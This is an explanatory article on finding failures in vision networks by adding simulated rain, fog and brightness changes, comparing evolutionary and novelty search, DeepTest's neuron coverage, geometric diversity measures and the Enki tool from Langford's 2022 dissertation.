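# Evolutionary search for diverse synthetic images to test and retrain vision networks for adverse conditions

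## Training gaps, simulated weather and evolutionary search

Evolutionary search for diverse synthetic images is a way of testing and retraining computer-vision networks. A program adds simulated rain, fog, glare or darkness to clear photographs, and a search algorithm modelled on natural selection selects which versions of the disturbance to add. Engineers use the altered images to find where a network fails, or as extra training material to make it fail less often. *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Langford's 2022 doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, describes one such tool, Enki, which he developed with his adviser, Betty Cheng. Driverless cars are among the intended uses. Real photographs of bad weather would serve the same purpose, but collecting and labelling them takes time and labour, and the biases of the people who choose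 them affect which cases are included.

### How a network learns, and what it misses

A deep neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a bias, and passes the result through an activation function, which amplifies some signals and blocks others. In an image classifier, the input is the pixel values and the output is a probability for each class. Training uses images that people have labelled. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. After many passes over the images, the loss stops falling, and the developers check the network on a test set of labelled images not used in training.

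A high test score is evidence that a network has done more than memorise its training images, but it predicts performance on new images only to the extent that they resemble the test images. Developers usually take the training and test images from one collection. If that collection contains only clear days, a network can score 91% and still fail in rain, and the developers will have no warning. Langford also points out that training and test images can share superficial regularities, and a network that relies on these will do well on both sets without having learned much about the objects. A coverage gap is a range of conditions that the training data lack and on which the network may therefore fail. Developers need labelled images from inside the gap to find out whether it does.

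### Measures and datasets

Suppose a classifier has to find the 10 photographs in a set of 100 that show a pedestrian. It labels 8 photographs "pedestrian" and is right about 6 of them.

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 6 pedestrians and 88 empty scenes, so 94%.
- Precision is the share of "pedestrian" answers that are right: 6 of 8, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the classifier finds: 6 of 10, or 60%.
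- The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 67%.

A program that never output "pedestrian" would have 90% accuracy and zero recall. Accuracy alone is therefore misleading when one class is much larger than another.

The experiments with Enki use two public datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of equal size: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Because the classes are equal in size, accuracy is a fair measure, and Langford's starting network reaches 91% on the unaltered test images. KITTI, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, contains road scenes from a camera on a car. It is used for object detection, in which the network draws a box around every car, pedestrian, cyclist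 and so on, and labels it. A detector can detect objects that aren't there as well as miss real ones, so its performance is measured by precision, recall and F-score. Langford trained a detector on 6,373 images, and on 1,108 others it had a precision of 77%, a recall of 88% and an F-score of 82%.

### Conditions, contexts and the size of the problem

An environmental condition is a kind of disturbance to the image, such as raindrops on the lens, fog or low brightness. A context is one specific setting of the condition's parameters. The transformation function is the program that applies the context to a clean image:

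x′ = T(g, x)

Here x is the clean image, g is the context and x′ is the disturbed image. Langford describes a raindrop by four parameters: horizontal position, vertical position, radius and blur. Each value is scaled to the size of the image, so the context (0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.02) puts a slightly blurred drop in the centre, with a radius one tenth of the image's size.

Nobody can tell in advance which drops will cause a network to make errors. In Langford's examples from CIFAR-10, one drop leaves the network's label for a deer unchanged, while another with a different size and position makes the label wrong. There are too many possible drops to test them all. On KITTI images, his ranges allow 1,242 horizontal positions, 375 vertical positions, radii from 0 to 123 pixels and blurs from 9 to 18 pixels, which gives about 578 million contexts counting only whole pixels. A network processing a thousand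 images a second would need almost a week to process one photograph in every context, and about twenty years for the 1,108 validation images.

Combining conditions multiplies the number of settings to test. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) combined speckle noise, glass blur, brightness changes and pixelation. Six levels of each, including "none", gave 6⁴ = 1,296 settings, and each setting meant running the network on 10,000 images. They tested every setting so that they could check their search method against the full results, but finer steps or a few more conditions would have made this impractical.

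A synthetic image is valid if a person would still give it its original label. Langford's range for brightness goes down to 0, which turns any photograph black. A black image is invalid, so a network's failure on it is not evidence of a flaw in the network.

The reality gap is the difference between simulated images and photographs of the real phenomenon. Langford's simulated raindrops are motionless hemispheres drawn by ray tracing. Real drops can run down the lens, and they also refract light into the picture from outside the frame. Langford assumed for these experiments that the gap was small enough to ignore.

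### Evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm searches a large space by breeding candidates. It represents each context as a string of numbers called a genome, which for a raindrop has four entries between 0 and 1. It generates a starting population of genomes at random and scores each one by applying the context to a sample of images, running the network on them, and computing the quantity the search is meant to increase.

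The algorithm next selects parents from among the higher scorers, often by tournament, drawing a few genomes at random and keeping the best. Crossover joins the first part of one parent's genome to the last part of another's. If the cut falls after the second number, the parents (0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6) produce (0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6), a drop with the first parent's position and the second's radius and blur. Mutation then changes some of the numbers by a small random amount, so that the population can reach values that neither parent had. The offspring, often together with the best of the older generation, form the next population, and the cycle repeats.

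Evolutionary searches test a small number of candidates. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) used populations of 50 for up to 50 generations to find situations in which simulated cars and robots fail. A search of that size over KITTI raindrops would try roughly one in every 230,000 possible contexts. Its results would therefore depend on which contexts it tries, which in turn depends on what the score rewards.

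### Four ways to choose contexts

The simplest method is to draw contexts at random from the permitted ranges. A search is worthwhile only if it beats this random baseline, since random draws need no tuning and can all run at once. However, random draws don't depend on how the network performs. If only large drops near the middle of the picture do harm, most of the draws are wasted, and the results vary from one batch to the next.

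A search can instead score each context by how much it lowers the network's accuracy. This suits an engineer who wants to know how bad things can get. It is less suitable for finding the different ways in which the network fails, because the population can converge on one kind of failure. Suppose a large, sharp drop just left of centre lowers accuracy more than anything else in the first generation. Selection repeatedly makes it a parent, crossover mixes it with increasingly similar genomes, and mutation shifts it by a pixel or two. After enough generations, the population may hold fifty versions of that drop, which all count as failures but teach the engineer hardly more than the first one did.

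This also happens in tests that don't involve raindrops. Bartlett and colleagues took INDAGO, an existing tool that searches only for failures, and added a second goal, distance from the situations already chosen. They grouped the failures by the path that the car or robot took, counted each group once, and found up to 83% more distinct failures for a driving agent and up to 40% more for a parking one. Those are best cases, and the agents were steering through simulators, which is quite different from labelling photographs. For image classifiers, BayesWarp, the tool in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026), steers altered images towards different wrong classes so that the search does not settle on one kind of mistake. On small networks for handwritten digits, it scored clearly higher for variety of failures than two rival tools. Failures also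 need to be counted carefully. The experiments in *DreamTest* (2026), on agents trained by trial and error, exclude exact repeats of known failures and then check separately whether the remaining ones are slight variations with the same outcome.

Searching for failure alone also tends to produce invalid images, such as entirely black photographs, because these lower accuracy the most. Arif and colleagues therefore gave their search two goals, a large drop in performance and a close resemblance to the original image, and looked for all the settings that no other setting beats on both. Their method found these up to 2.15 times faster than the other searches they tried. Across their image, text and code benchmarks, it still had to evaluate between 36% and 89% of all 1,296 settings, and at the upper end, trying every setting would have taken little more work.

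Novelty search rewards candidates for differing from what it has already found, rather than for getting closer to a goal, on the chance that some of the differences lead to something useful. Lehman and Stanley (2008) first described it in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, drawing on research into artificial life, where simulated creatures evolve with no aim beyond surviving and reproducing. Their reasoning, set out at length in *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), is that a score for closeness to a goal can steer a search away from it. For example, someone with a finger in each end of a woven finger trap has to push the fingers together before pulling them out, and a search that rewards only progress would discard that first step.

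For this the algorithm needs a description of what each candidate does. In image testing that is the behaviour vector, the numbers that record how a network responds to a context. The algorithm also keeps an archive of the most different candidates so far. The novelty score of a candidate x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours μ₁ … μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

In the original method, the neighbours come from both the archive and the current population, and a candidate enters the archive if its score passes a threshold. In the simplest case, the behaviour is the network's accuracy alone, so the appearance of the drops does not affect the score. Suppose the archive holds contexts with accuracies of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, and k is 2. A new context with an accuracy of 0.88 lies 0.02 and 0.03 from its nearest neighbours and scores 0.025. One with an accuracy of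 0.55 scores 0.275 and is far more likely to enter the archive, although the archive already contains a much worse failure.

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots in two mazes with dead ends close to the exit. One search rewarded robots for finishing near the exit. The other, novelty search, rewarded them for finishing where no robot had finished before. On the harder maze, the first search succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39. Picking parents at random succeeded in 4, so rewarding closeness to the exit did not help there, and novelty search was doing more than searching at random. On the easier maze, both searches always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with 56,000 for the other search.

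The same paper shows some of the method's limits. With two outer walls removed, robots could keep finding new places in the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for the goal-driven search. Results also depend on which behaviour is recorded. Success fell to 11 of 40 runs when the only thing recorded was the distance from the exit. Describing each robot's behaviour with as many as 400 numbers did no harm, which seems encouraging for networks with thousands of neurons. But Lehman and Stanley attribute this partly to an algorithm that builds simple robot controllers before complicated ones, and a search over raindrops with four parameters each does not progress from simple to complicated in this way.

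The maze experiments used novelty to reach the exit, whereas image testing aims to produce a varied archive. The maze results therefore cannot show whether such an archive exposes more faults than the same number of random drops. Testers have still adopted the idea, and not only for images. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) uses an archive to guide its search towards different kinds of failure.

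Quality-diversity search looks for contexts that are both varied and severe. Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, define it as the search for a large collection of solutions that are as diverse and as high-performing as possible. In the grid version, the most widely used form of which is MAP-Elites according to *Extract-QD Framework* (2025), an engineer first picks a few features, such as the drop's radius and its distance from the centre, and divides their ranges into cells. Each cell holds the context that has reduced the network's accuracy the most so far, and a new context replaces it only if it reduces accuracy further. Near-copies of the big central drop therefore fall into a single cell, which keeps only the most damaging one, while a small drop near the edge keeps its own cell even if it does little damage. However, the engineer has to choose the features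 in advance, and if they are radius and distance, two drops that differ only in blur fall into the same cell and one of them is lost.

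## DeepTest and neuron coverage as a guide to testing

A search can also score images by what happens inside the network. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool of the same name for testing networks that steer cars. The tool alters road photographs and keeps the versions that activate neurons no earlier image had activated. The reasoning comes from ordinary software testing, where a fault can go unnoticed in a line of code that no test runs. Tian and colleagues believed DeepTest was the first systematic, automated tool for testing cars driven by neural networks, and Langford later used it as the main comparison for Enki.

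### Altering the photographs

DeepTest has nine image transformations. It changes brightness by adding a constant to every pixel, and contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant. Translation, scaling, shearing and rotation move the pixels, as if the camera had shifted or tilted. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Tian and colleagues created the rain and fog effects by stacking several Adobe Photoshop filters.

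DeepTest evaluated three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed second, third and sixth in a steering competition run by the online-education company Udacity. Each takes images from a camera on the car and outputs a steering angle.

### Neuron coverage and the greedy search

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). It is the share of a network's neurons that at least one image in a set activates:

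neuron coverage = activated neurons / all neurons

DeepTest scales each neuron's output relative to the rest of its layer and counts the neuron as activated if the result is above 0.2. Take a toy network with eight neurons, A to D in one layer and E to H in the next, and show it three versions of a photograph:

| Image | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
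| Clear | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4/8 = 50% |
| Blurred | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4/8 = 50% |
| Brightened | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 6/8 = 75% |

The clear image activates neurons A, C, E and H. The blurred image activates the same four, so a search guided by neuron coverage discards it, even though the strongest neuron in the second layer has changed from E to H and the steering angle may well have changed too. The brightened image activates two new neurons, B and F, so the search keeps it whether or not the network steers correctly.

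DeepTest searches by applying two transformations in a row to one photograph, with randomly chosen settings. If the result activates a new neuron, DeepTest saves it as a test image, adds it to the images to be transformed further, and tries the same two transformations first next time. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it moves on to the next photograph. The search is greedy, which means it accepts any immediate gain in coverage. It is not an evolutionary algorithm because it has no population or crossover.

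In the coverage experiments, Tian and colleagues used only the seven simpler transformations, without rain or fog. They first made 7,000 images by applying each transformation at ten settings to 100 photographs. These raised the coverage of Chauffeur's image-processing part from 46% to 75%, and the greedy search then reached 88% with 254 images. For Epoch, coverage rose from 25% to 41% with the 7,000 images and to 51% with 221 images from the search. But each of the 7,000 images had a single transformation, while the search applied at least two. Tian and colleagues did not try random pairs of transformations, which might have raised coverage as much.

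### Deciding that a steering angle is wrong

Nobody has labelled the altered images with a correct steering angle. DeepTest gets round this with a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a program's outputs for related inputs should compare. Fog does not move the road, so a car should steer in fog much as it does in clear air. An exact match would be too strict, because a car can safely take slightly different angles. DeepTest therefore accepts an answer if

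(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ is the human driver's steering angle for the original photograph, θₜ is the angle the network predicts for the altered one, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original photographs. The tester chooses λ. The rule uses the labels of the original photographs, so the altered ones don't need new labels.

Tian and colleagues mostly report results for λ = 5, which is a lenient setting. Steering angles are scaled from −1 to 1, which covers 25 degrees in either direction, and Chauffeur's mean squared error is 0.06. DeepTest therefore reports an error only when Chauffeur is off by more than about 0.55, or 14 degrees.

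Rotating a photograph by 30 degrees might change the correct steering angle, so DeepTest has a second rule for the simple transformations. It counts errors only at settings where the network's average error stays close to its error on the original photographs. This removes many false alarms, but it would also exclude a brightness setting that made the network fail on nearly every photograph.

### Errors, false positives and retraining

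At these settings DeepTest reported 6,339 errors. Tian and colleagues then looked through them and judged 130 to be false positives, in which the car would have steered safely:

| Source of the images | Reported errors | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 4,448 | 34 |
| Greedy search | 820 | 46 |
| Rain | 741 | 23 |
| Single simple transformations | 330 | 27 |
| Total | 6,339 | 130 |

(The article's running text swaps the totals for rain and fog, but its tables agree with each other.)

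The search therefore produced about 13% of the errors. Most of the rest came from adding fog to photographs, and one network, Rambo, made 4,112 errors in fog, 65% of the total. These could all come from a single weakness. The totals also depend heavily on λ. Reported errors in rain fall from 6,133 at λ = 1 to 63 at λ = 10. Tian and colleagues did not count the errors from an equal number of random combinations, so we cannot tell from their results whether pursuing coverage found more errors than chance would have.

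The retraining experiment did not use the search either. Tian and colleagues added rain and fog to images from a separate Udacity recording, put a random 66% of the resulting images into Epoch's training data, and tested the retrained network on the remaining 34%. The mean squared error fell from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, the 46% improvement highlighted in the article, and from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog. It also fell slightly on the original images, from 0.10 to 0.09, so retraining did not worsen steering in clear weather.

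This is evidence that a network can learn to cope with one artificial rain effect, but only weak evidence that it can learn to cope with real rain. The test images had the same Photoshop effect as the training images. They also came from the same recording, and a random split can put nearly identical neighbouring frames in both the training and test sets. Some of the improvement may come from training on more images of that road. Retraining on clear images from the recording would have tested this.

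### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Tian and colleagues supported the use of coverage by showing that it varies with the steering angle. The rank correlation between the two, which measures how far they rise together on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.78 for Epoch but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. All three correlations are statistically significant, but the last two are very weak and negative. A correlation with steering angle also does not show that coverage is related to mistakes.

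A search that rewards newly activated neurons also gets no further guidance once every neuron has been activated. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% neuron coverage, and reports unusual behaviour that appeared only after coverage was complete. Pei and colleagues, by contrast, found that all 10,000 test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. The results can differ this much because coverage depends on the network and the threshold. In the DeepTest experiments, 100 unaltered photographs covered 97% of the neurons in one part of Rambo and 25% of those in Epoch.

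Later experiments mostly went against the premise. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the limited correlation named in its title. Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural images and can even coincide with finding fewer faults. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes evidence that the earlier criteria do not easily combine strong error detection with sensitivity to test diversity.

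Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test images. Researchers who proposed coverage criteria usually validated them on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes computed to fool the network. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) reports that several studies found a correlation between coverage and errors when the test set included adversarial examples, but no significant correlation when it contained only natural images.

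### Counting faults and measuring diversity

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared coverage with the diversity of the images themselves. They first had to decide what to count, since near-identical errors probably share one cause. They grouped the errors as follows:

1. Run the network on the training and test images and collect every image that it mislabels.
2. Pass those images through VGG-16, a network already trained on a large photograph collection, and record 512 numbers describing each image's content.
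3. Add two more numbers for each image, its true class and the class the network gave it.
4. Compress these 514 numbers into fewer dimensions and run a clustering algorithm that looks for dense groups. Discard images that belong to no group.
5. Count each remaining cluster as one fault.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped 3,575 errors made by ResNet20, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, into 177 clusters. To check whether the errors in a cluster shared a cause, they retrained the network with 85% of the images in one cluster and tested it on the other 15%. Over the ten largest clusters, the retrained network correctly labelled an average of 69% of these test images, compared with 30% of the images in other clusters. The original network had mislabelled all of them. Errors in the same cluster therefore do share causes to some extent, though the 30% suggests that different clusters also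 have some causes in common. The smaller clusters were not tested.

Their most successful measure was geometric diversity. Put the VGG-16 features of a set S of images into a matrix V, with one row per image. Then

G(S) = det(V · Vᵀ)

This is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square of area 1, so G = 1. If the second image has features (0.9, 0.1), its feature vector points in almost the same direction as the first, and G drops to 0.01. For two identical images, G is 0. Computing G requires no access to the network under test. G rose steadily as Aghababaeyan and colleagues increased the number of image classes in a set from one to ten.

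The main experiment used six pairings of a network with a dataset. For each pairing, Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random sets of test images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000, and tested whether sets that scored higher on each measure contained more faults. This gave 30 correlations per measure. For geometric diversity, all 30 were positive and statistically significant. A simpler diversity measure, based on the standard deviation of the features, had 10 such correlations, and neuron coverage had 2. The best of six other coverage criteria had 5.

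The correlations for geometric diversity are consistent but modest. They lie between 0.25 and 0.37 on CIFAR-10, on street-view house numbers, and for one of the two MNIST networks. Squaring them suggests that diversity accounts for roughly 6% to 14% of the variation in how the sets rank by faults. Neuron coverage did much worse, but a tester who picked the more diverse of two random sets would still often pick the one with fewer faults.

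There is also a risk of circularity, because the same VGG-16 features determine both the diversity score and most of what defines a fault. Images spread widely across those features may therefore fall into more clusters almost automatically. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested for this by clustering all the test images, including the correctly labelled ones, and found that sets covering more of these clusters did not contain significantly more faults. That is reassuring, but defining the faults with features from an unrelated network would be a stronger check. The result also depends on how they count faults, since preliminary experiments that counted every error separately found no significant correlation for diversity or for coverage.

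The 2023 journal version of *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* also compares geometric diversity with coverage. Only 13 of 175 correlations were positive and significant, so a more varied set of images does not reliably activate more neurons. These results come from random sets of ordinary photographs, so they do not establish that a search for diverse weather would find more faults. Enki also differs in that it looks for diversity in the network's responses, not in the images.

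### The case for coverage

Defenders of coverage can point out that it was never meant only to predict faults. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a way to inspect a network's internals and judge whether a test set is adequate, and supplies a tool that reports six kinds of coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test set of only strange cases might expose many faults and still have low coverage, because it leaves ordinary cases untested. On this view, coverage can be a useful record of what the tests have exercised even if it correlates weakly with faults. This is a reasonable defence of coverage reports, but it does not justify DeepTest's use of coverage to decide which images to keep in a search for errors.

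Other researchers have tried to design better criteria. A simple threshold treats outputs of 0.21 and 0.99 as the same, so some variants divide each neuron's range into sections and count how many the tests reach. These variants were among the criteria that performed poorly compared with geometric diversity. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed a replacement, Neural Coverage, which drops thresholds and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. In their experiments it outperformed the older criteria.

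Kim and colleagues disputed this. Kim had earlier helped develop a rival criterion, surprise coverage, but the objection can be checked with simple arithmetic. If two images give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so testing more images reduces the coverage. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring images that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the images. The final score is 62.5 if the images with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, and 100 if the other two do. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

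Kim and colleagues also questioned how the criteria had been compared by Yuan and colleagues, who assumed that ordinary test images should score higher than images with small adversarial changes that leave the network's answers the same. Kim and colleagues tested both kinds of image on 101 copies of a network with deliberately inserted faults. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the faulty copies and the altered ones exposed 46, a very small difference that does not support the assumed order. They recommend judging coverage criteria by the real or inserted faults they help find, and note that no comprehensive collection of real faults yet exists for this purpose.

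*Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) extends work on coverage to language models. Comparing coverage measures has been difficult, partly because their programs are incompatible or no longer run. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) brings neuron coverage, its variants and several alternatives together in one tool. One alternative, input distribution coverage, uses a separate network to describe the images and counts which combinations of features the test set contains. Kim and colleagues say it correlates strongly with fault detection, which is consistent with the better results for diversity measured on images. Kao and colleagues describe how to run all these measures but do not test which finds the most faults.

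## How Enki searches for diverse contexts

Enki keeps a context if the network's response to it differs from the responses already in the archive, whereas DeepTest keeps an altered photograph if it activates a new neuron. The response Enki compares includes how well the network labels the photographs, so a context can enter the archive without activating any new neurons.

Enki also applies each context to many photographs and measures the overall effect, whereas each DeepTest result applies to a single photograph. Langford argues that this lets developers draw general conclusions, such as which sizes of raindrop are more likely to cause errors. The disadvantage is that Enki is likely to pass over a small drop that hides the object in only a few photographs, because such a drop barely changes the overall scores.

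### The algorithm

The developer names each parameter of the condition, sets its permitted range, and supplies the transformation function and a procedure for measuring the network's behaviour. Parameters can be real numbers, whole numbers or categories. Enki scales them all to between 0 and 1 to form the genome. The genome has one number when the condition is brightness alone, and six when it combines brightness, contrast and a raindrop.

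Enki begins with an empty archive and ten random genomes. It then repeats five steps for 50 generations:

1. Enki selects parents by tournament, with a tournament size of three, favouring genomes with high novelty scores.
2. Single-point crossover recombines the parents' genomes at a random cut.
3. Creep mutation gives each number in the new genome a 14% chance of rising or falling by a random amount, up to 20%.
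4. Enki takes a sample of clear training photographs, applies the new context to all of them, runs the network on the results and records the behaviour vector.
5. Enki calculates a novelty score for each context, discards contexts that do not exceed a threshold, and adds the rest to the archive. If the archive then holds more than 50 contexts, Enki removes those that contribute least to its diversity.

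Enki evaluates about 500 contexts, ten in each of 50 generations, and keeps 50. For KITTI raindrops, 500 is less than one in a million of the 578 million possibilities. CIFAR-10 photographs are much smaller. Langford allows 32 positions in each direction, radii from 0 to 9 pixels and blurs from 1 to 2 pixels, which gives 32 × 32 × 10 × 2 = 20,480 drops if we count only whole pixels. Enki's 500 evaluations cover about one in 41 of these. A network processing a thousand images a second could try all 20,480 on a sample of 1,000 photographs in less than six hours, so on CIFAR-10 it would be practical to check how much of the full range of behaviour the archive contains.

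The search can produce far fewer than 500 distinct contexts. A brightness genome has only one number, so only mutation can change it; crossover has nothing to recombine. With a 14% mutation rate and ten genomes, mutation produces an average of 1.4 new brightness values per generation, or about 70 over the whole search. The other evaluations repeat old values. Raindrop genomes produce more distinct contexts because crossover can combine one drop's position with another's size.

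The threshold in step 5 affects the search as well as the archive. In Langford's pseudocode, contexts that do not exceed it also leave the population, so they cannot become parents. A high threshold could leave Enki with few parents, while with a low one, most of the selection would happen when contexts are removed later. Langford does not give the threshold's value, so anyone repeating the experiments would have to choose one.

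### The novelty score

Enki scores a context much as Lehman and Stanley did, by the mean Euclidean distance from its behaviour vector to its k nearest neighbours. Enki uses k = 3.

Suppose the behaviour vector contains only the network's accuracy, and the archive holds five contexts with accuracies of 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.20. A candidate with an accuracy of 0.89 is 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04 away from its three nearest neighbours, so its score is 0.06 / 3 = 0.02. A candidate with an accuracy of 0.40 is 0.20, 0.20 and 0.45 away from its three nearest neighbours, so its score is 0.85 / 3 = 0.283. With a threshold of 0.05, only the second candidate enters the archive.

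If this small archive has room for only five contexts, Enki must now remove one. Langford does not define exactly how Enki measures a context's contribution to diversity, but the novelty score is a natural choice. The contexts at 0.88 and 0.85 tie for the lowest score, 0.11. Removing the one at 0.88 changes the archive as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracies | 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 |
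| Mean novelty score | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Lowest score | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Highest score | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Langford looks for two signs of a successful search. A rising mean score shows that the archived contexts are moving apart, and a narrowing gap between the highest and lowest scores shows that they are becoming more evenly spaced.

Unlike Lehman and Stanley's method, Enki compares candidates only with the archive and not with the current population, so two nearly identical contexts in the same generation can both score highly and enter the archive together. Enki relies on the later removal step to remove such near-duplicates. However, removal also means that the search can return to behaviour it has already archived and discarded.

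Random variation can also be mistaken for novelty. The pseudocode draws a new sample of photographs for each context, so repeating a context, such as a brightness value, can produce slightly different results. With 1,000 photographs and a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, close to the score of 0.02 in the example. Using the same photographs throughout the search would prevent this variation.

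Enki tends to find contexts that cause errors, even though it does not select for them. Langford's CIFAR-10 network labels about nine in ten undisturbed photographs correctly, so a disturbance can lower its accuracy much more than raise it. An archive with accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 0.9 would average 0.45, even if most raindrops did not lower accuracy.

Searching for diverse contexts can also turn up larger errors in a system without a neural network. Langford ran Enki on a simulation of a one-fifth-scale vehicle to test its throttle controller. Each context was a 60-second sequence of target speeds, and Enki searched for sequences that differed in how far the vehicle's speed strayed from the targets. The average squared error was 2.43 over 1,250 sequences from Enki, compared with 1.05 over 1,250 random ones. Errors cannot fall below zero, so a search for different errors will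 mostly find larger ones.

### Why Enki ignores the look of the raindrops

Enki compares raindrops by their effect on the network's accuracy. Comparing their genomes and keeping the drops that looked most different would take less computation, because it would not require running the network, but differences in appearance can be misleading. Two drops in opposite corners look very different but may both leave accuracy at 90%, so the developer learns almost the same thing from each. Two drops in the same place, one slightly larger, may leave it at 80% and 55%. Enki would favour this second pair, while an archive based on appearance would favour the first.

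Langford contrasts this with earlier work that used novelty search to generate test data for object-oriented software. That work looked for differences between the test inputs instead of the program's behaviour. Comparing behaviour can reveal that a small change in a context has a large effect, but it makes the archive specific to one network. A retrained network may respond differently to the same drops, so finding a diverse set for it would require a new search.

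Langford's plots of one raindrop archive show a random assortment of drops in the first generation. By generation 30, the archive had moved towards large drops near the centre of the image, because these produced the widest range of behaviour. This is probably because the objects in the photographs tend to be near the centre. Small drops at the edge would then barely change the network's answers, and since their behaviour vectors are nearly the same, a few can represent the rest. Large central drops cover different parts of the object, and shifting one slightly may determine whether the network can still recognise it.

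The final archive looks less varied to a person than the random one. It also depends partly on the permitted parameter ranges, since a larger maximum radius might have produced larger drops. Because Enki does not account for how often each kind of drop occurs, average accuracy over the archive is not an estimate of accuracy in real rain.

Enki does not check whether the altered images are valid. A completely black image, for example, can enter the archive because it produces unusual behaviour. Other black images are then close to it and add little diversity, so novelty search is less likely than a search for failures to fill the archive with them. But the first one can remain, so developers need to inspect the archive.

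### The behaviour vector

For image classifiers and object detectors, Langford records three kinds of measurement over the sample of altered photographs:

- The F-score for each class, which makes ten numbers for CIFAR-10.
- Neuron coverage, which is one number.
- The activation pattern, which has one entry for each neuron in the activation layers. The entry is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not.

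Enki records a separate F-score for each class, so it can distinguish a drop that makes the network miss cats from one that makes it miss trucks, even if overall accuracy is the same. It also uses the activation pattern to distinguish contexts that use different parts of the network, which Langford compares to execution paths in ordinary software. Neuron coverage would treat two contexts as the same if they activated equal numbers of neurons.

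Enki counts a neuron as active if its output is above zero, whereas DeepTest uses a threshold of 0.2. Most of the activation functions in Langford's networks turn negative values into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Enki adds up each neuron's output over the whole sample, so a single photograph can make the neuron count as active. With a large sample, many neurons may be active in every context, so the pattern of active neurons would contain less information about how the contexts differ.

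The three kinds of measurement also contribute very unequally to the distance. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network has 5,000 neurons. One context lowers all ten F-scores from 0.9 to 0.2 without changing the activation pattern. Another leaves the F-scores alone but turns 50 neurons on and 50 others off, so neuron coverage stays the same. Their distances from the undisturbed network are:

| Change | Without weights | With each group averaged |
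|---|---|---|
| All ten F-scores fall by 0.7 | √(10 × 0.7²) ≈ 2.2 | √(4.9 / 10) = 0.7 |
| 100 of 5,000 neurons switch | √(100 × 1²) = 10 | √(100 / 5,000) ≈ 0.14 |

Without weights, a 2% change in the activation pattern counts for more than four times as much as a collapse in the network's performance. Ten neurons switching count as much as all ten F-scores falling from 1 to 0. If the squared differences are averaged within each group, the collapse in performance counts for more than the change in activation. A developer might choose other weights.

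Langford scales every entry to between 0 and 1, but this does not solve the problem, because the activation pattern still has far more entries. He lists no weights in his description of the algorithm or his table of settings. If Enki used the Euclidean distance without weights, the activation pattern could have determined most of its choices. Enki would then have searched mainly for contexts that activate different neurons, much as DeepTest does, but without requiring neurons that had not been activated before.

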